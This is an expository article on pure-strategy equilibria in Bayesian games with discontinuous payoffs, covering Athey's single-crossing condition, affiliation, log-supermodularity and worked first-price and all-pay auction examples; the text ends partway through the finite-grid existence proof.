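# Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Games with Discontinuous Payoffs: The Single-Crossing Condition and Its Use in Auctions

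## Pure strategies, payoff jumps and the existence problem

In game theory, a pure-strategy equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody randomises and nobody would gain by changing strategy alone. Economists use such equilibria to predict how people bid in auctions, which makes sense only if an equilibrium exists. The standard existence theorems assume that payoffs change little when actions change little, but in an auction one extra cent can turn a losing bid into a winning one. *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Athey, 2001) proves that a large class of auctions still has a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which a bidder who values the object more never bids less. The theorem has since become a central tool of auction theory.

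### Games with private information

Athey's theorem concerns Bayesian games, in which each player has private information before acting, called a type, and all players know the joint distribution of types. A type might be how much a painting is worth to a bidder, or an oil company's estimate of what lies under a tract of seabed. The assumption that all players start from the same joint distribution is called the common prior. Almost all of the existence literature relies on it; *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) is one exception.

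In Athey's set-up, each type is a number in an interval and the types have a joint density f, so the distribution is atomless, meaning no single type has positive probability. A pure strategy assigns each type one action, while a mixed strategy, which many authors call a "behavioural strategy", assigns each type a lottery over actions.

Take two players, and let player 2 use the pure strategy s₂. Player 1 knows t₁ but not t₂, and can expect from an action a the payoff

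U₁(a, t₁) = ∫ u₁(a, s₂(t₂), t₁, t₂) f(t₂ | t₁) dt₂.

Here u₁ is player 1's payoff once all actions and types are known, U₁ is player 1's interim payoff, and f(t₂ | t₁) is the density of the rival's type given player 1's own. With more rivals, the integral runs over all their types. An action that maximises a type's interim payoff is a best reply for that type, and a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies each of which is a best reply to the others. One can check whether a pure strategy is a best reply one type at a time. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, bases a proof on the observation that a pure strategy is a best reply exactly when it picks a best reply for almost every type. "Almost every" excludes sets of types with probability zero, which don't affect any player's expected payoff.

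In an auction model with private values, a bidder's value for the object depends only on the bidder's own type, while with interdependent values it also depends on the other bidders' types. The extreme case is a common value, where the object is worth the same to everyone and bidders differ only in what they know about it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) judged the common-value model a much better approximation than independent private values for mineral rights and financial assets, and added that most real auctions have elements of both.

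Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, set up a general model with room for both. From that paper comes the usual assumption about how types depend on each other, affiliation. Roughly, a high type for one bidder makes high types for the others more likely. The exact requirement is that the joint density be log-supermodular. For two bidders this means that, whichever lower and higher type one picks for each,

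f(high, high) · f(low, low) ≥ f(high, low) · f(low, high).

Independent types satisfy the inequality with equality. Positively correlated types can violate it, because correlation is an average over all types and the inequality must hold for every choice of four types.

The existence question comes up in several auction formats. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins the object and pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid. With private values, bidding one's value is then optimal whatever the others do, so existence is a serious question only when values are interdependent. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their own bid. Economists use this format to model lobbying and other contests.

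Other formats deal with several identical units. In a pay-your-bid (or "discriminatory") auction, each bidder names a price for each unit wanted, the highest bids win, and the winners pay what they bid. A uniform-price auction picks the winning bids the same way but sells every unit at one price, such as the highest losing bid. In a double auction, the sellers also act strategically by naming asking prices while the buyers bid, and the rules set a price at which they trade. Every format also needs a tie-breaking rule, often a fair lottery, for equal bids that cannot all win.

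### A game with two actions and no pure equilibrium

A pure equilibrium can fail to exist even without payoff jumps. In 1982, Radner and Rosenthal gave examples with finitely many actions, where continuity is not an issue. Athey retells one of them, a version of matching pennies.

Two players each choose A₀ or A₁. If the choices match, player 2 pays player 1 one dollar, and otherwise no money changes hands. The types have no effect on the payoffs. The pair (t₁, t₂) is uniformly distributed on the triangle 0 ≤ t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ 1, so each player's type gives information about the other's. Player 1 knows that t₂ is uniformly distributed between t₁ and 1, and player 2 knows that t₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and t₂.

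A mixed-strategy equilibrium is easy to find. If every type of both players tosses a fair coin, nobody can gain by deviating.

Suppose there were an equilibrium in pure strategies, and let S be the set of types at which player 2 plays A₁. At t₁, player 1's best reply is A₁ if S fills more than half of the interval from t₁ to 1, and A₀ if it fills less than half. In both cases the probability of a match is above ½. It is exactly ½ only if S fills exactly half of the interval. A best reply by player 1 therefore makes the overall probability of a match at least ½. By the same reasoning, a best reply by player 2, who wants to avoid a match, makes it at most ½. In equilibrium it must then equal ½, which requires S to fill exactly half of the interval from t₁ to 1 for every t₁. Subtracting one such interval from another shows that S must fill exactly half of *every* interval between 0 and 1, however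 short, so player 2 would have to switch between the two actions infinitely fast. No measurable set can fill half of every interval, because by Lebesgue's density theorem it fills nearly all or nearly none of a small enough interval around almost any point.

The game has no pure equilibrium because the types are correlated. If they were independent and uniform on [0, 1], player 1 would have the same beliefs about t₂ at every t₁, and S would need to fill only half of [0, 1] as a whole. It would then be a pure equilibrium for both players to play A₀ when their type is below ½ and A₁ when it is above.

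The types in this example are affiliated. The density is constant on the triangle, and if two pairs of types lie in the triangle, so do their componentwise maximum and minimum, which is all that the inequality above requires. Athey's single-crossing condition still fails because of how the correlation combines with the payoffs. The condition requires that higher types want higher actions whenever the rivals' strategies are monotone. But when player 1 moves from A₀ to A₁ as t₁ rises, a player 2 with a high type thinks A₁ more likely and prefers A₀, so higher types of player 2 want lower actions.

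### What happens at a tie

Payoff jumps are a separate problem, as a small first-price auction shows. A bidder values the object at 0.90 and faces one rival. The rival bids exactly 0.40 with probability 0.3, uniformly between 0 and 0.40 with probability 0.5, and uniformly between 0.40 and 0.80 with probability 0.2. A fair coin breaks ties.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
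| Just below 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| Just above 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The figures in the first and last rows are limits. Raising the bid from just below 0.40 to just above it increases the expected payoff from about 0.25 to about 0.40, however small the change in the bid. The bidder also has no best reply. A bid of 0.41 yields about 0.394 and a bid of 0.401 about 0.399. The payoff keeps rising towards 0.40 as the bid falls towards the rival's bid of 0.40, but drops to 0.325 when the two bids are equal.

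The payoff also jumps when the rival's behaviour changes. If the bidder stays at 0.40 and the rival raises the bid of 0.40 slightly, the bidder loses in the case that used to be a tie settled by coin toss, and the bidder's payoff falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

Nash's existence theorem of 1950 covers games with finitely many pure strategies, where expected payoffs are automatically continuous in the players' mixing probabilities. Glicksberg's theorem of 1952 allows infinitely many actions, but requires that each player's action set be compact, as a closed interval of bids is, and that each payoff be jointly continuous in all players' actions. The first-price auction violates the continuity condition. Proofs of this kind use continuity to ensure that a best reply exists and that a limit of best replies is also a best reply. In the example, a best reply can fail to exist. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium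 in Discontinuous Games*, identifies the same obstacle in price competition between firms, where the lowest-priced seller takes the market, and in elections, where a small shift of policy can give a candidate enough votes to win.

Dasgupta and Maskin proved in 1986 that a pure equilibrium exists if, among other conditions, payoffs are upper semicontinuous. This is weaker than continuity and lets a payoff jump up at a limit, but never down. The bidder's payoff in the example violates this condition, because it jumps down when the bid falls to 0.40. Reny says theorems of this type tend not to be very useful in economic settings. Weaker conditions, especially Reny's own better-reply security, apply much more widely.

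In equilibrium, a rival would usually not bid exactly 0.40 so often, because a competitor could profit by bidding slightly more. But a proof of existence has to cover all strategies, including foolish ones, and cannot assume what it is meant to prove. If the rival's bids were spread smoothly, a tiny increase in the competitor's bid would win only a tiny additional share of cases, and the interim payoff would be continuous. As Athey observes, the jumps in expected payoffs come from mass points, which are bids that some rival makes with positive probability.

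### Purification, supermodular games and the gap they left

Before 2001, economists had two general methods for finding pure equilibria in Bayesian games. One, called purification, was to start from a mixed equilibrium and remove the randomness. Mixed equilibria are comparatively easy to obtain. In *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985), Milgrom and Weber showed that they exist when payoffs are continuous and types are not too strongly dependent (perfect correlation, for example, is ruled out).

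Purification uses the type itself as the randomising device. Suppose that types are independent and that each player's payoff depends on the player's own type and on everyone's actions. Then rivals care only how often a player takes each action, not which types take it. If the distribution of types is atomless, the types can be divided among the actions so that each action occurs as often as before and each type still plays one of its best replies. This is how the switch at ½ replaced the coin toss above. Radner and Rosenthal proved in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* that a pure equilibrium always exists in this setting if the number of actions is finite. Milgrom and Weber relaxed independence slightly, requiring only that types be independent conditional on a common state of the world, which takes finitely many values and may affect payoffs.

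These theorems cover an auction with independent private values and bids in whole cents, but many of the auctions that economists care about fall outside them. If types are correlated, rivals with different types hold different beliefs about a bidder's type, and a single division of the bidder's types has to give the right bid probabilities under all of those beliefs. Player 2 could not meet this requirement in the triangle example. If values are interdependent, a bidder cares which of the rival's types bid high, because the rival's type carries information about the object's value. The theorems also need not hold when bids form a continuum. He, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games*, recall a two-player game by Khan, Rath and Sun that has mixed equilibria but no pure one, even though types are independent and uniform,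 values are private, and payoffs are continuous on the action interval [−1, 1].

*Purification of Bayes Nash equilibrium with correlated types and interdependent payoffs* (Barelli and Duggan, 2015) later extended purification to a large class of finite-action games with these features. *Pure-strategy equilibria in Bayesian games* (He and Sun, 2019) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for purification, which is roughly that some of what each player knows has no bearing on the other players' payoffs. But purification alone gives no reason to expect higher types to bid more, which matters a good deal for auctions.

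The other method came from Vives, who in 1990 proved existence for supermodular games. In these games, if one player raises their action at every type, the others want to raise theirs too. The result does not require strategies to be monotone in type, and it is powerful for games with this structure. First-price auctions lack the structure, as Reny notes in the 2011 paper. When a rival bids more, a bidder may want to bid more or less. Suppose that a rival bids 0.20 with a low type and 0.50 with a high type, each equally likely, and that a bidder with value 0.90 must bid in whole cents. Bidding 0.51 wins for certain and brings 0.39, while bidding 0.21 beats only the low type and brings an expected 0.345, so the bidder chooses 0.51. If the rival's high type raises its bid to 0.52, the bidder goes up to 0.53 and still earns 0.37. If the high type instead bids 0.60, outbidding it would bring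 only 0.29, so the bidder does better to drop to 0.21.

Araujo and de Castro date the study of auctions with asymmetric bidders to Vickrey in 1961. If bidders are alike, it is often possible to write down a formula for the equilibrium bid and verify it. There is usually no such formula when bidders differ, and the general methods just described did not provide another way to prove that an equilibrium exists.

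### What a monotone equilibrium is good for

Many applied theorists are reluctant to settle for mixed equilibria, because a player who maximises expected payoff never gains by randomising. Greinecker and Podczeck (2013) note in *Purification and Independence* that an optimal lottery can only mix actions that are optimal by themselves. A mixed equilibrium therefore requires players who are indifferent to randomise in just the right proportions. Searching for a pure equilibrium case by case is not a practical substitute for an existence theorem, either. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves that deciding whether a finite Bayesian game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, even with two players in symmetric positions, so no known method does it quickly in all cases.

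Monotonicity adds testable predictions. In a monotone equilibrium, a bidder with a higher type never bids less, and in Athey's example from industrial economics, a firm with lower marginal cost should have a larger market share. A mixed equilibrium, or a pure one in which bids rise and fall as the type increases, need not imply anything of this kind. With only two actions, such as entering a market or staying out, a monotone strategy reduces to a single threshold per player. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) uses this to turn equilibrium play into a simple statistical model.

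For auctions the main benefit is probably calculus. Take a first-price auction with two bidders and independent private values, and suppose that the rival's strategy is strictly increasing and differentiable. Let φ(b) be the value at which the rival bids b, and let F be the distribution of the rival's value, with density f. A bid of b wins whenever the rival's value is below φ(b). A bidder with value v therefore maximises (v − b)F(φ(b)), and at the best bid

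(v − b) f(φ(b)) φ′(b) = F(φ(b)).

The left side is the gain from winning slightly more often, and the right side is the cost of paying slightly more whenever the bidder would have won anyway. If both values are uniform on [0, 1], the solution is for each bidder to bid half of their value. Economists use such first-order conditions to compute bids, compare auction formats and infer bidders' unobserved values from observed bids. He and his colleagues give this as one reason for studying a continuum of bids even though real bids come in cents.

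This first-order condition assumes that the auction has an equilibrium in strictly increasing strategies. If a strategy is not strictly increasing, φ does not exist, and at a mass point the probability of winning has no derivative. Monotonicity is useful even before a strategy is known to be smooth, because a monotone function has a derivative at almost every point.

Athey proves that such an equilibrium exists in four steps. The first is to check the single-crossing condition by studying the decision of a single bidder whose rivals use monotone strategies, which is far easier than looking for an equilibrium directly. The second step restricts all bidders to a finite grid of bids. A monotone strategy is then a step function, described by a short list of the types at which the bid rises, and a classical fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium. The third step makes the grid progressively finer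 and takes a limit of the equilibria, which is possible because every bounded sequence of monotone functions has a subsequence that converges to a monotone function. The fourth step shows that the limit has no mass points at which bidders would tie for the object, since such ties would bring back the payoff jump from the 0.40 example. This step needs a separate argument because a pure equilibrium can exist for every finite set of actions and disappear when the actions form a continuum, as in an example by Fullerton and McAfee (1999) that Athey cites.

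## Checking the single-crossing condition

To apply Athey's theorem to an auction, one has to show that a bidder with a higher type wants to bid more whenever all rivals use monotone strategies. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the solutions of an optimisation problem to rise with a parameter, which here is the bidder's type.

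### The single-crossing property

Let h(a, t) be the payoff of a player of type t who takes action a. For a higher action a_H and a lower action a_L, write the gain from the higher one as

Δ(t) = h(a_H, t) − h(a_L, t).

The function h has the single-crossing property if, for every such pair of actions and all types t_L < t_H,

- Δ(t_L) ≥ 0 implies Δ(t_H) ≥ 0, and
- Δ(t_L) > 0 implies Δ(t_H) > 0.

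As the type rises, the gain can go from negative to positive but never back. The gain does not have to grow, so it can be 5 for a low type and 1 for a high type. The stronger property of increasing differences requires that the gain never fall as the type rises. Athey also uses a weak form of single crossing, in which Δ(t_L) > 0 implies only Δ(t_H) ≥ 0, so a positive gain may drop to zero.

Single crossing depends only on how each type ranks the actions, so any increasing transformation of the payoff, such as converting money to utility, preserves it. Quah and Strulovici (2012) point out in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* that such transformations usually do not preserve increasing differences.

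A type may have several best actions, so to say that best actions rise with the type, we have to compare sets. Under the strong set order, a set A is above a set B if, for every a in A and every b in B, the larger of the two is in A and the smaller is in B. For example, {0.3, 0.4} is above {0.2, 0.3}, but {0.2, 0.4} is not above {0.1, 0.3}, because the larger of 0.2 and 0.3 is not in {0.2, 0.4}.

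By Milgrom and Shannon's lemma, in the form that Athey uses, a payoff function has the single-crossing property if and only if, for every set of available actions, the best actions rise with the type in the strong set order. Suppose that b is best for the low type, a is best for the high type, and b > a. The low type finds b at least as good as a, so by the first half of the definition the high type does too, and b is also best for the high type. If the low type strictly preferred b, then by the second half the high type would too, and a could not be best for the high type. So the low type is indifferent, and a is also best for the low type. Conversely, if the property fails for some pair of actions, the best actions do not rise with the type when only those two are available.

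A higher type can therefore choose a lower action than a lower type does only if both actions are best for both types. *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics* (1995) gives conditions for a requirement weaker than the strong set order, that some increasing choice of best actions exists, and for a stronger one, that no decreasing choice exists.

Later work has relaxed the single-crossing property. Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, introduced a more general way of ordering payoff functions that still yields monotone choices. Amir and Rietzke (2025) showed that much weaker conditions are enough to compare just two solution sets, such as those of a monopolist and a social planner. Their result probably helps less with auctions, where best replies have to rise over a whole interval of types.

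### From one payoff function to a game

A game satisfies the single-crossing condition (SCC) if each player's interim payoff has the single-crossing property whenever every other player uses a monotone strategy. The property need not hold when any rival's strategy is not monotone.

This restriction matters when types are correlated. Suppose that a bidder in a first-price auction chooses between bids of 0.10 and 0.40. With a value of 0.60, the bidder believes that the rival's type is low with probability 0.9, and with a value of 0.70, that it is high with probability 0.9. If the rival bids 0 with a low type and 0.30 with a high type, then at the value 0.60 the expected payoff is 0.45 from bidding 0.10 and 0.20 from bidding 0.40. At the value 0.70 these payoffs are 0.06 and 0.30, so the bidder bids more when the value is higher. If instead the rival bids 0.30 with a low type and 0 with a high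 type, the payoffs are 0.05 and 0.20 at the value 0.60, and 0.54 and 0.30 at the value 0.70, so the bidder bids less when the value is higher. The SCC does not cover this second case because the rival's strategy is decreasing.

Checking the SCC is an exercise in comparative statics, the study of how a best choice varies with a parameter. The rivals' strategies need not be optimal. When the SCC holds, each player has at least one monotone best reply to rivals who use monotone strategies. The SCC does not restrict how a bidder reacts when rivals bid more, so it can hold in first-price auctions, where Vives's method fails.

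Looking only at monotone rivals has a cost, however. He, Sun and Xu (2025), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, construct a game with two players, two actions (1 and 2) and independent types, uniform on [0, 1]. If player 2 switches from action 1 to action 2 at the type x, player 1's gain from taking action 2 instead of action 1 is

(7/4 − 2x)(1 + x/6 − 2t₁/3).

The second factor is always positive, so the sign of the gain depends on x alone and single crossing holds. In the game's only monotone equilibrium, x is 7/8, which leaves every type of player 1 indifferent. But if player 2 sometimes takes the wrong action by mistake, however rarely, player 1's gain becomes strictly decreasing in t₁. Low types then prefer the higher action and high types the lower one, so the monotone equilibrium is not robust to mistakes. Strengthening single crossing to increasing differences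 guarantees a robust monotone equilibrium in games with finitely many one-dimensional actions.

### A check with two bids

The simplest auction to check is a first-price auction with independent private values. Let a bidder's type t be the bidder's value, and suppose that, given the rivals' strategies, a bid of 0.3 wins with probability 0.5 and a bid of 0.4 with probability 0.7. The gain from the higher bid is

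0.7(t − 0.4) − 0.5(t − 0.3) = 0.2t − 0.13.

The gain from the higher bid is negative for t below 0.65 and positive above it, so it crosses zero once, from below. Its slope, 0.2, is the increase in the probability of winning. A higher bid never lowers that probability, so the same argument works for any two bids. If both bids win equally often, the gain is constant. The argument relies on independence, which makes each bid's probability of winning the same for every t. It does not require the rivals' strategies to be monotone.

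If values are affiliated, a bidder with a higher value t expects stronger competition, so the probabilities of winning fall as t rises. The table gives an example consistent with affiliation and a rival who uses a monotone strategy.

| Value | Chance of winning with 0.3 | Chance of winning with 0.4 | Payoff from 0.3 | Payoff from 0.4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.150 | 0.140 | −0.010 |
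| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

The gain from the higher bid rises and then falls, so the payoff does not have increasing differences, but the gain still crosses zero only once. The higher bid is better exactly when the ratio of its payoff to the lower bid's payoff exceeds 1. That ratio is the product of (t − 0.4)/(t − 0.3), which rises with t, and the ratio of the two chances of winning, which also rises, from 1.4 to 1.75 to 2. The product therefore rises from 0.93 to 1.4 to 1.67, and once it passes 1 it stays above 1.

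### Supermodular and log-supermodular payoffs

The argument from differences generalises to supermodular payoffs, and the argument from ratios to log-supermodular ones. For a twice differentiable function, supermodularity means that the cross-derivative ∂²h/∂x∂y is nonnegative for every pair of variables. Log-supermodularity of a positive function means the same for ln h. Athey derives most of her results from five facts about these properties:

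1. If a payoff is supermodular or log-supermodular in action and type, it has the single-crossing property.
2. Sums of supermodular functions are supermodular, and products of log-supermodular functions are log-supermodular.
3. Both properties survive if one replaces each variable by a nondecreasing function of it.
4. Affiliated types, by definition, have a log-supermodular joint density.
5. Both properties survive averaging over the rivals' types if types are affiliated. For supermodularity, the payoff has to be supermodular in the player's action and each type. For log-supermodularity, it has to be log-supermodular in the action and all types together.

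A proof usually starts with the third fact. A rival's action is a function of the rival's type, and if that function is nondecreasing, substituting it into the payoff preserves both properties. This step uses the assumption that rivals' strategies are monotone. The fifth fact then gives the interim payoff, and the first gives single crossing.

The fifth fact is simple to explain for supermodular payoffs, where the gain from a higher action rises with every player's type. A higher type raises a player's gain directly, and it also shifts the player's beliefs towards higher rival types, at which the gain is larger. Athey notes that this argument works under a weaker condition than full affiliation, namely that a higher own type makes every "upper" set of rival types more likely. An upper set contains all types above any of its members. The log-supermodular case is harder because a sum of log-supermodular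 functions need not be log-supermodular.

*Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) checks the condition for a first-price auction with affiliated private values. Given all the bids, a bidder's chance of winning is 1 for the sole highest bid, 1/k for a k-way tie at the top, and 0 otherwise. This function is log-supermodular, even with ties, and remains so when we substitute the rivals' monotone strategies and multiply by the density of types. Averaging over the rivals' types then gives a chance of winning that is log-supermodular in the bidder's bid and value. The gain from winning, t − b, is also log-supermodular when the bid b is below the value t, so the payoff is the product of two log-supermodular functions.

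The argument depends on the allocation rule. Suppose two units are for sale and three bidders each want one. Bidder 1 wins a unit if only bidder 2 or only bidder 3 bids more, but loses if both do. Combining each rival's higher bid from the two winning cases therefore gives a case in which bidder 1 loses, which log-supermodularity does not allow.

Athey's Theorem 3 shows that a game satisfies the SCC if types are affiliated and each player's payoff is supermodular both in all players' actions and in the player's own action together with each player's type. Examples include coordination games and markets in which a product becomes more useful as more people buy it. Vives's theorem already gives a pure equilibrium in these games, and Athey's result adds that there is one in monotone strategies.

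Two-player games in which each player wants to do less when the other does more can also fit if we reverse the order of one player's actions. An example is a duopoly in which firms choose quantities and privately know their costs. A firm with lower cost wants to produce more, so firm 1's type has to be minus its cost. If we order firm 2's actions from large quantities to small ones, its type has to be its cost. The theorem then requires firm 2's cost to be affiliated with *minus* firm 1's cost. Among positively affiliated costs, only independent ones satisfy this requirement.

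Theorem 4 replaces supermodularity by log-supermodularity. If each player's payoff is nonnegative and log-supermodular in all actions and types, and types are affiliated, the game satisfies the SCC. Athey's main example is price competition between firms with differentiated products. Firm i has marginal cost t_i, charges a_i and earns

(a_i − t_i) Dⁱ(a),

where Dⁱ is the demand for its product at the prices a. The markup a_i − t_i is log-supermodular. Raising the price from 3 to 4 multiplies the markup by 1.5 if the cost is 1 and by 2 if the cost is 2. If demand falls from 10 to 6, the low-cost firm's profit drops from 20 to 18, while the high-cost firm's profit rises from 10 to 12. Log-supermodular demand means that a firm's customers become less sensitive to its price when rivals charge more. Several standard demand functions have this property, including the logit. Existence follows from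 either theorem if there are finitely many actions, or if actions form an interval and payoffs are continuous. The second case excludes auctions, because of their payoff jumps.

### When one variable sums up what a bidder does not know

With interdependent values, a bidder's payoff from winning can be negative, in which case its logarithm is undefined. Athey has another method for cases in which a single random variable s, affiliated with the bidder's own type t, sums up everything else that matters to the bidder. With one rival, s is the rival's type.

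In the earlier example of a first-price auction, suppose a bidder raises her bid from 0.3 to 0.4 against a rival of type s, and there are no ties. If the rival bids less than 0.3, the bidder wins either way and pays 0.1 more. If the rival bids between 0.3 and 0.4, the bidder wins instead of losing and gains the object's value minus 0.4. If the rival bids above 0.4, the bidder loses either way and the gain is zero. The rival's bid and the object's value both rise with s, so as s rises, the gain from the higher bid is negative at first, may then become positive, and ends at zero. This pattern violates the full single-crossing property in s but satisfies the weak form.

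Now raise the bidder's own type from t_L to t_H. By affiliation, the ratio r(s) = f(s | t_H)/f(s | t_L) rises with s. Let r₀ be its value at the point where g changes sign. Where g is negative, r(s) is at most r₀, and where g is positive, r(s) is at least r₀. In both cases g(s)r(s) ≥ r₀g(s), and averaging over s gives

∫ g(s) f(s | t_H) ds ≥ r₀ ∫ g(s) f(s | t_L) ds.

If the expected gain is positive for the low type, it is also positive for the high type, provided r₀ is not zero. Athey rules out r₀ = 0 by assuming that the set of possible values of s is the same for every t. The bidder's own type also raises the object's value, which strengthens the result.

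The same method covers signalling games in which an entrant sees a noisy signal of an established firm's costs. It also covers common-value auctions in which the bidders' types are independent given the object's value, because s can be that value. With several rivals and general interdependent values, there is usually no such variable.

### Why single crossing can disappear in an average

Single crossing is often easy to verify for each fixed list of rivals' types. But the SCC concerns the interim payoff, which averages over those types, and an average of single-crossing functions need not be single-crossing.

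| Gain from the higher action | Low type | High type |
|---|---|---|
| State A | −1 | −1 |
| State B | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | −0.5 |

In each state the gain never changes sign, so it meets the requirement that it cross zero at most once, from below. If the two states are equally likely, the expected gain is half the sum of the gains in the two states, so the low type prefers the higher action and the high type prefers the lower one.

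The single-crossing condition can fail in an all-pay auction with affiliated values. Suppose that raising the bid from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 for a bidder with value 0.6, and from 0.05 to 0.10 for a bidder with value 0.7, who expects a much stronger rival. The better chance of winning is worth 0.18 to the first bidder and 0.035 to the second. Both pay the extra 0.1 whether or not they win, so the first bidder gains 0.08 from the higher bid and the second loses 0.065.

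Quah and Strulovici found out exactly when averaging is safe. Let f and g be two gain functions with the single-crossing property, and suppose that at some type t_L the first is positive and the second negative. Their condition, signed-ratio monotonicity, requires that for every higher type t_H

−g(t_L)/f(t_L) ≥ −g(t_H)/f(t_H),

and the same with f and g exchanged. In words, the loss in one state must not grow relative to the gain in the other as the type rises. In the table the ratio grows from 0.5 to 2.

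Every weighted sum αf + βg with nonnegative weights has the single-crossing property if and only if f and g satisfy this condition. The condition is necessary because setting α = −g(t_L)/f(t_L) makes αf + g zero at t_L. Single crossing then requires the sum to be at least zero at t_H, and rearranging gives the inequality. Conversely, if αf + g is at least zero at t_L and g is negative there, then α is at least as large as the ratio −g/f at t_L. By the condition, α is also at least as large as the ratio at t_H, so the sum is at least zero at t_H.

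Two nondecreasing functions always satisfy the condition, which is why averaging preserves increasing differences. With more than two states, one has to check every pair, because f may satisfy the condition with both g and h even though g and h do not satisfy it with each other. If all pairs pass, the average has the single-crossing property for any probabilities of the states. If a pair fails, the average fails for some probabilities, but not necessarily for those in the game at hand. For example, if state B in the table has probability 0.1, the expected gains are −0.7 and −0.85, and both types prefer the lower action.

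Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, restate the theorem and note that the original wording omits the condition that each function must have the single-crossing property by itself. For example, the gain could be 1 for the low type and −1 for the high type in every state. The ratio condition then holds trivially, because no two states have gains of opposite sign for the same type, but the average gain does not have the single-crossing property.

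Curello and colleagues also connect the condition with attitudes to risk. Economists call higher types more risk-averse if, whenever a low type prefers some alternative for certain to a lottery over others, every higher type does too. Curello and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if all payoff differences have the single-crossing property and the gains of each alternative over the others satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. Choi and Smith (2017) extended the aggregation result to quasi-concave functions, which have no more than one peak. A weighted sum of them is again quasi-concave if the rising part of each is more risk-averse than the falling part of any.

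In a game with several rivals, the "state" is a list of types, and checking every pair of lists is demanding. Quah and Strulovici therefore prove a second theorem, which requires checking only pairs where one list is at least as high as the other in every entry. The gain must then also have the single-crossing property in the rivals' types and satisfy a similar ratio condition in each of them. The theorem still applies when types are affiliated, because multiplying the gain by a log-supermodular density preserves these conditions. It also implies that averaging preserves log-supermodularity, as in Athey's fifth fact.

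The authors apply the single-crossing condition to price competition between risk-averse firms, each of which has private information about the demand for its own product. Theorem 4 covers the risk-neutral case if demand is log-supermodular and rises with rivals' prices. When firms are risk-averse, profit is replaced by the utility of profit, which need not be log-supermodular. Logarithmic utility is still easy to handle, because the logarithm of a log-supermodular profit function is supermodular. For other utility functions, the authors assume that relative risk aversion falls with wealth and stays on one side of 1, and they add assumptions about how demand responds to rivals' prices.

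### Common mistakes

Apart from checking payoffs for known rival types instead of interim payoffs, several errors are easy to make.

- Checking only the first half of the definition. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give a first-price auction with affiliated private values and permitted bids of 0, 1/4 and 1/2, none above the bidder's value. A bidder with value 5/16 knows that the rival will bid 1/4, and strictly prefers a bid of 1/4, which ties, to a bid of 0. With value 7/16 the bidder knows that the rival will bid 1/2, so 0 and 1/4 both lose and the strict preference disappears. The cause is that some combinations of values have zero density. The first half of the definition still holds, and the paper proves existence by a separate argument for densities that are constant on finitely many blocks.
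- Taking logarithms of negative payoffs. In a first-price auction with private values, the log-supermodular argument applies only to bids below the bidder's value. One has to exclude higher bids or deal with them separately.
- Ignoring how types depend on each other. In another example from the same paper, two bidders' values are (0, 1), (½, ½) or (1, 0) with equal probability, and bids are multiples of 0.1 that may not exceed the bidder's value. A bidder with value 1 knows that the rival has value 0 and bids 0.1. Monotonicity would then force a bidder with value ½ to bid at most 0.1. But that bidder faces a rival who also has value ½, and would do better to bid 0.2 against such a low bid. No monotone equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies.
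- Considering only smooth, strictly increasing strategies of the rivals. The SCC must hold against every monotone strategy, including those with jumps and flat stretches, so one has to compare pairs of bids instead of taking derivatives, and include ties.
- Concluding from a failed test that the SCC fails. Supermodularity, log-supermodularity and affiliation are sufficient conditions. To show that the SCC fails, one needs a particular list of monotone strategies for the rivals, two actions and two types for which the gain crosses zero the wrong way.

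## Existence when bids lie on a finite grid

Athey's Theorem 1 shows that a game with finitely many actions for each player has a monotone equilibrium if it satisfies the SCC, types have a bounded joint density and expected payoffs are finite. For an auction with bids in whole cents, the SCC is therefore the main condition to check. Athey points out that the result still holds with reserve prices, even if they vary from bidder to bidder. The proof does not use mixed strategies, so it does not need the independence assumptions behind the older purification theorems.

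### Monotone strategies as lists of numbers

Let the permitted bids be b₀ < b₁ < … < b_M, and let types lie between 0 and 1. A monotone strategy never lowers the bid as the type rises, so its graph is a staircase. We can describe it by its jump points x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_M, where x_m is the type at which the player starts to bid b_m or more. With permitted bids of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, for example, the vector (0.3, 0.7) means bidding 0 for types below 0.3, 0.1 for types between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.2 for types above 0.7. If two jump points coincide, the player skips a bid, so (0.5, 0.5) means going straight from 0 to 0.2. The vector doesn't specify the bid exactly at a jump point, but this doesn't matter because a single type has probability zero.

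The set of all such vectors is closed and bounded, so it is compact. It is also convex, because the average of two ascending lists is ascending. For example, the average of (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.4, 0.6), which represents another monotone strategy on the same grid. Averaging the bids themselves would not work, because the average of 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.15, which is not a permitted bid.

### Why the optimal jump points form a convex set

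With the jump points of all rivals fixed, each type of a player has at least one best bid because there are finitely many bids. The SCC and Milgrom and Shannon's lemma imply that the set of best bids rises with the type in the strong set order. Choosing the highest best bid for each type therefore gives a monotone best reply, so at least one optimal vector of jump points exists.

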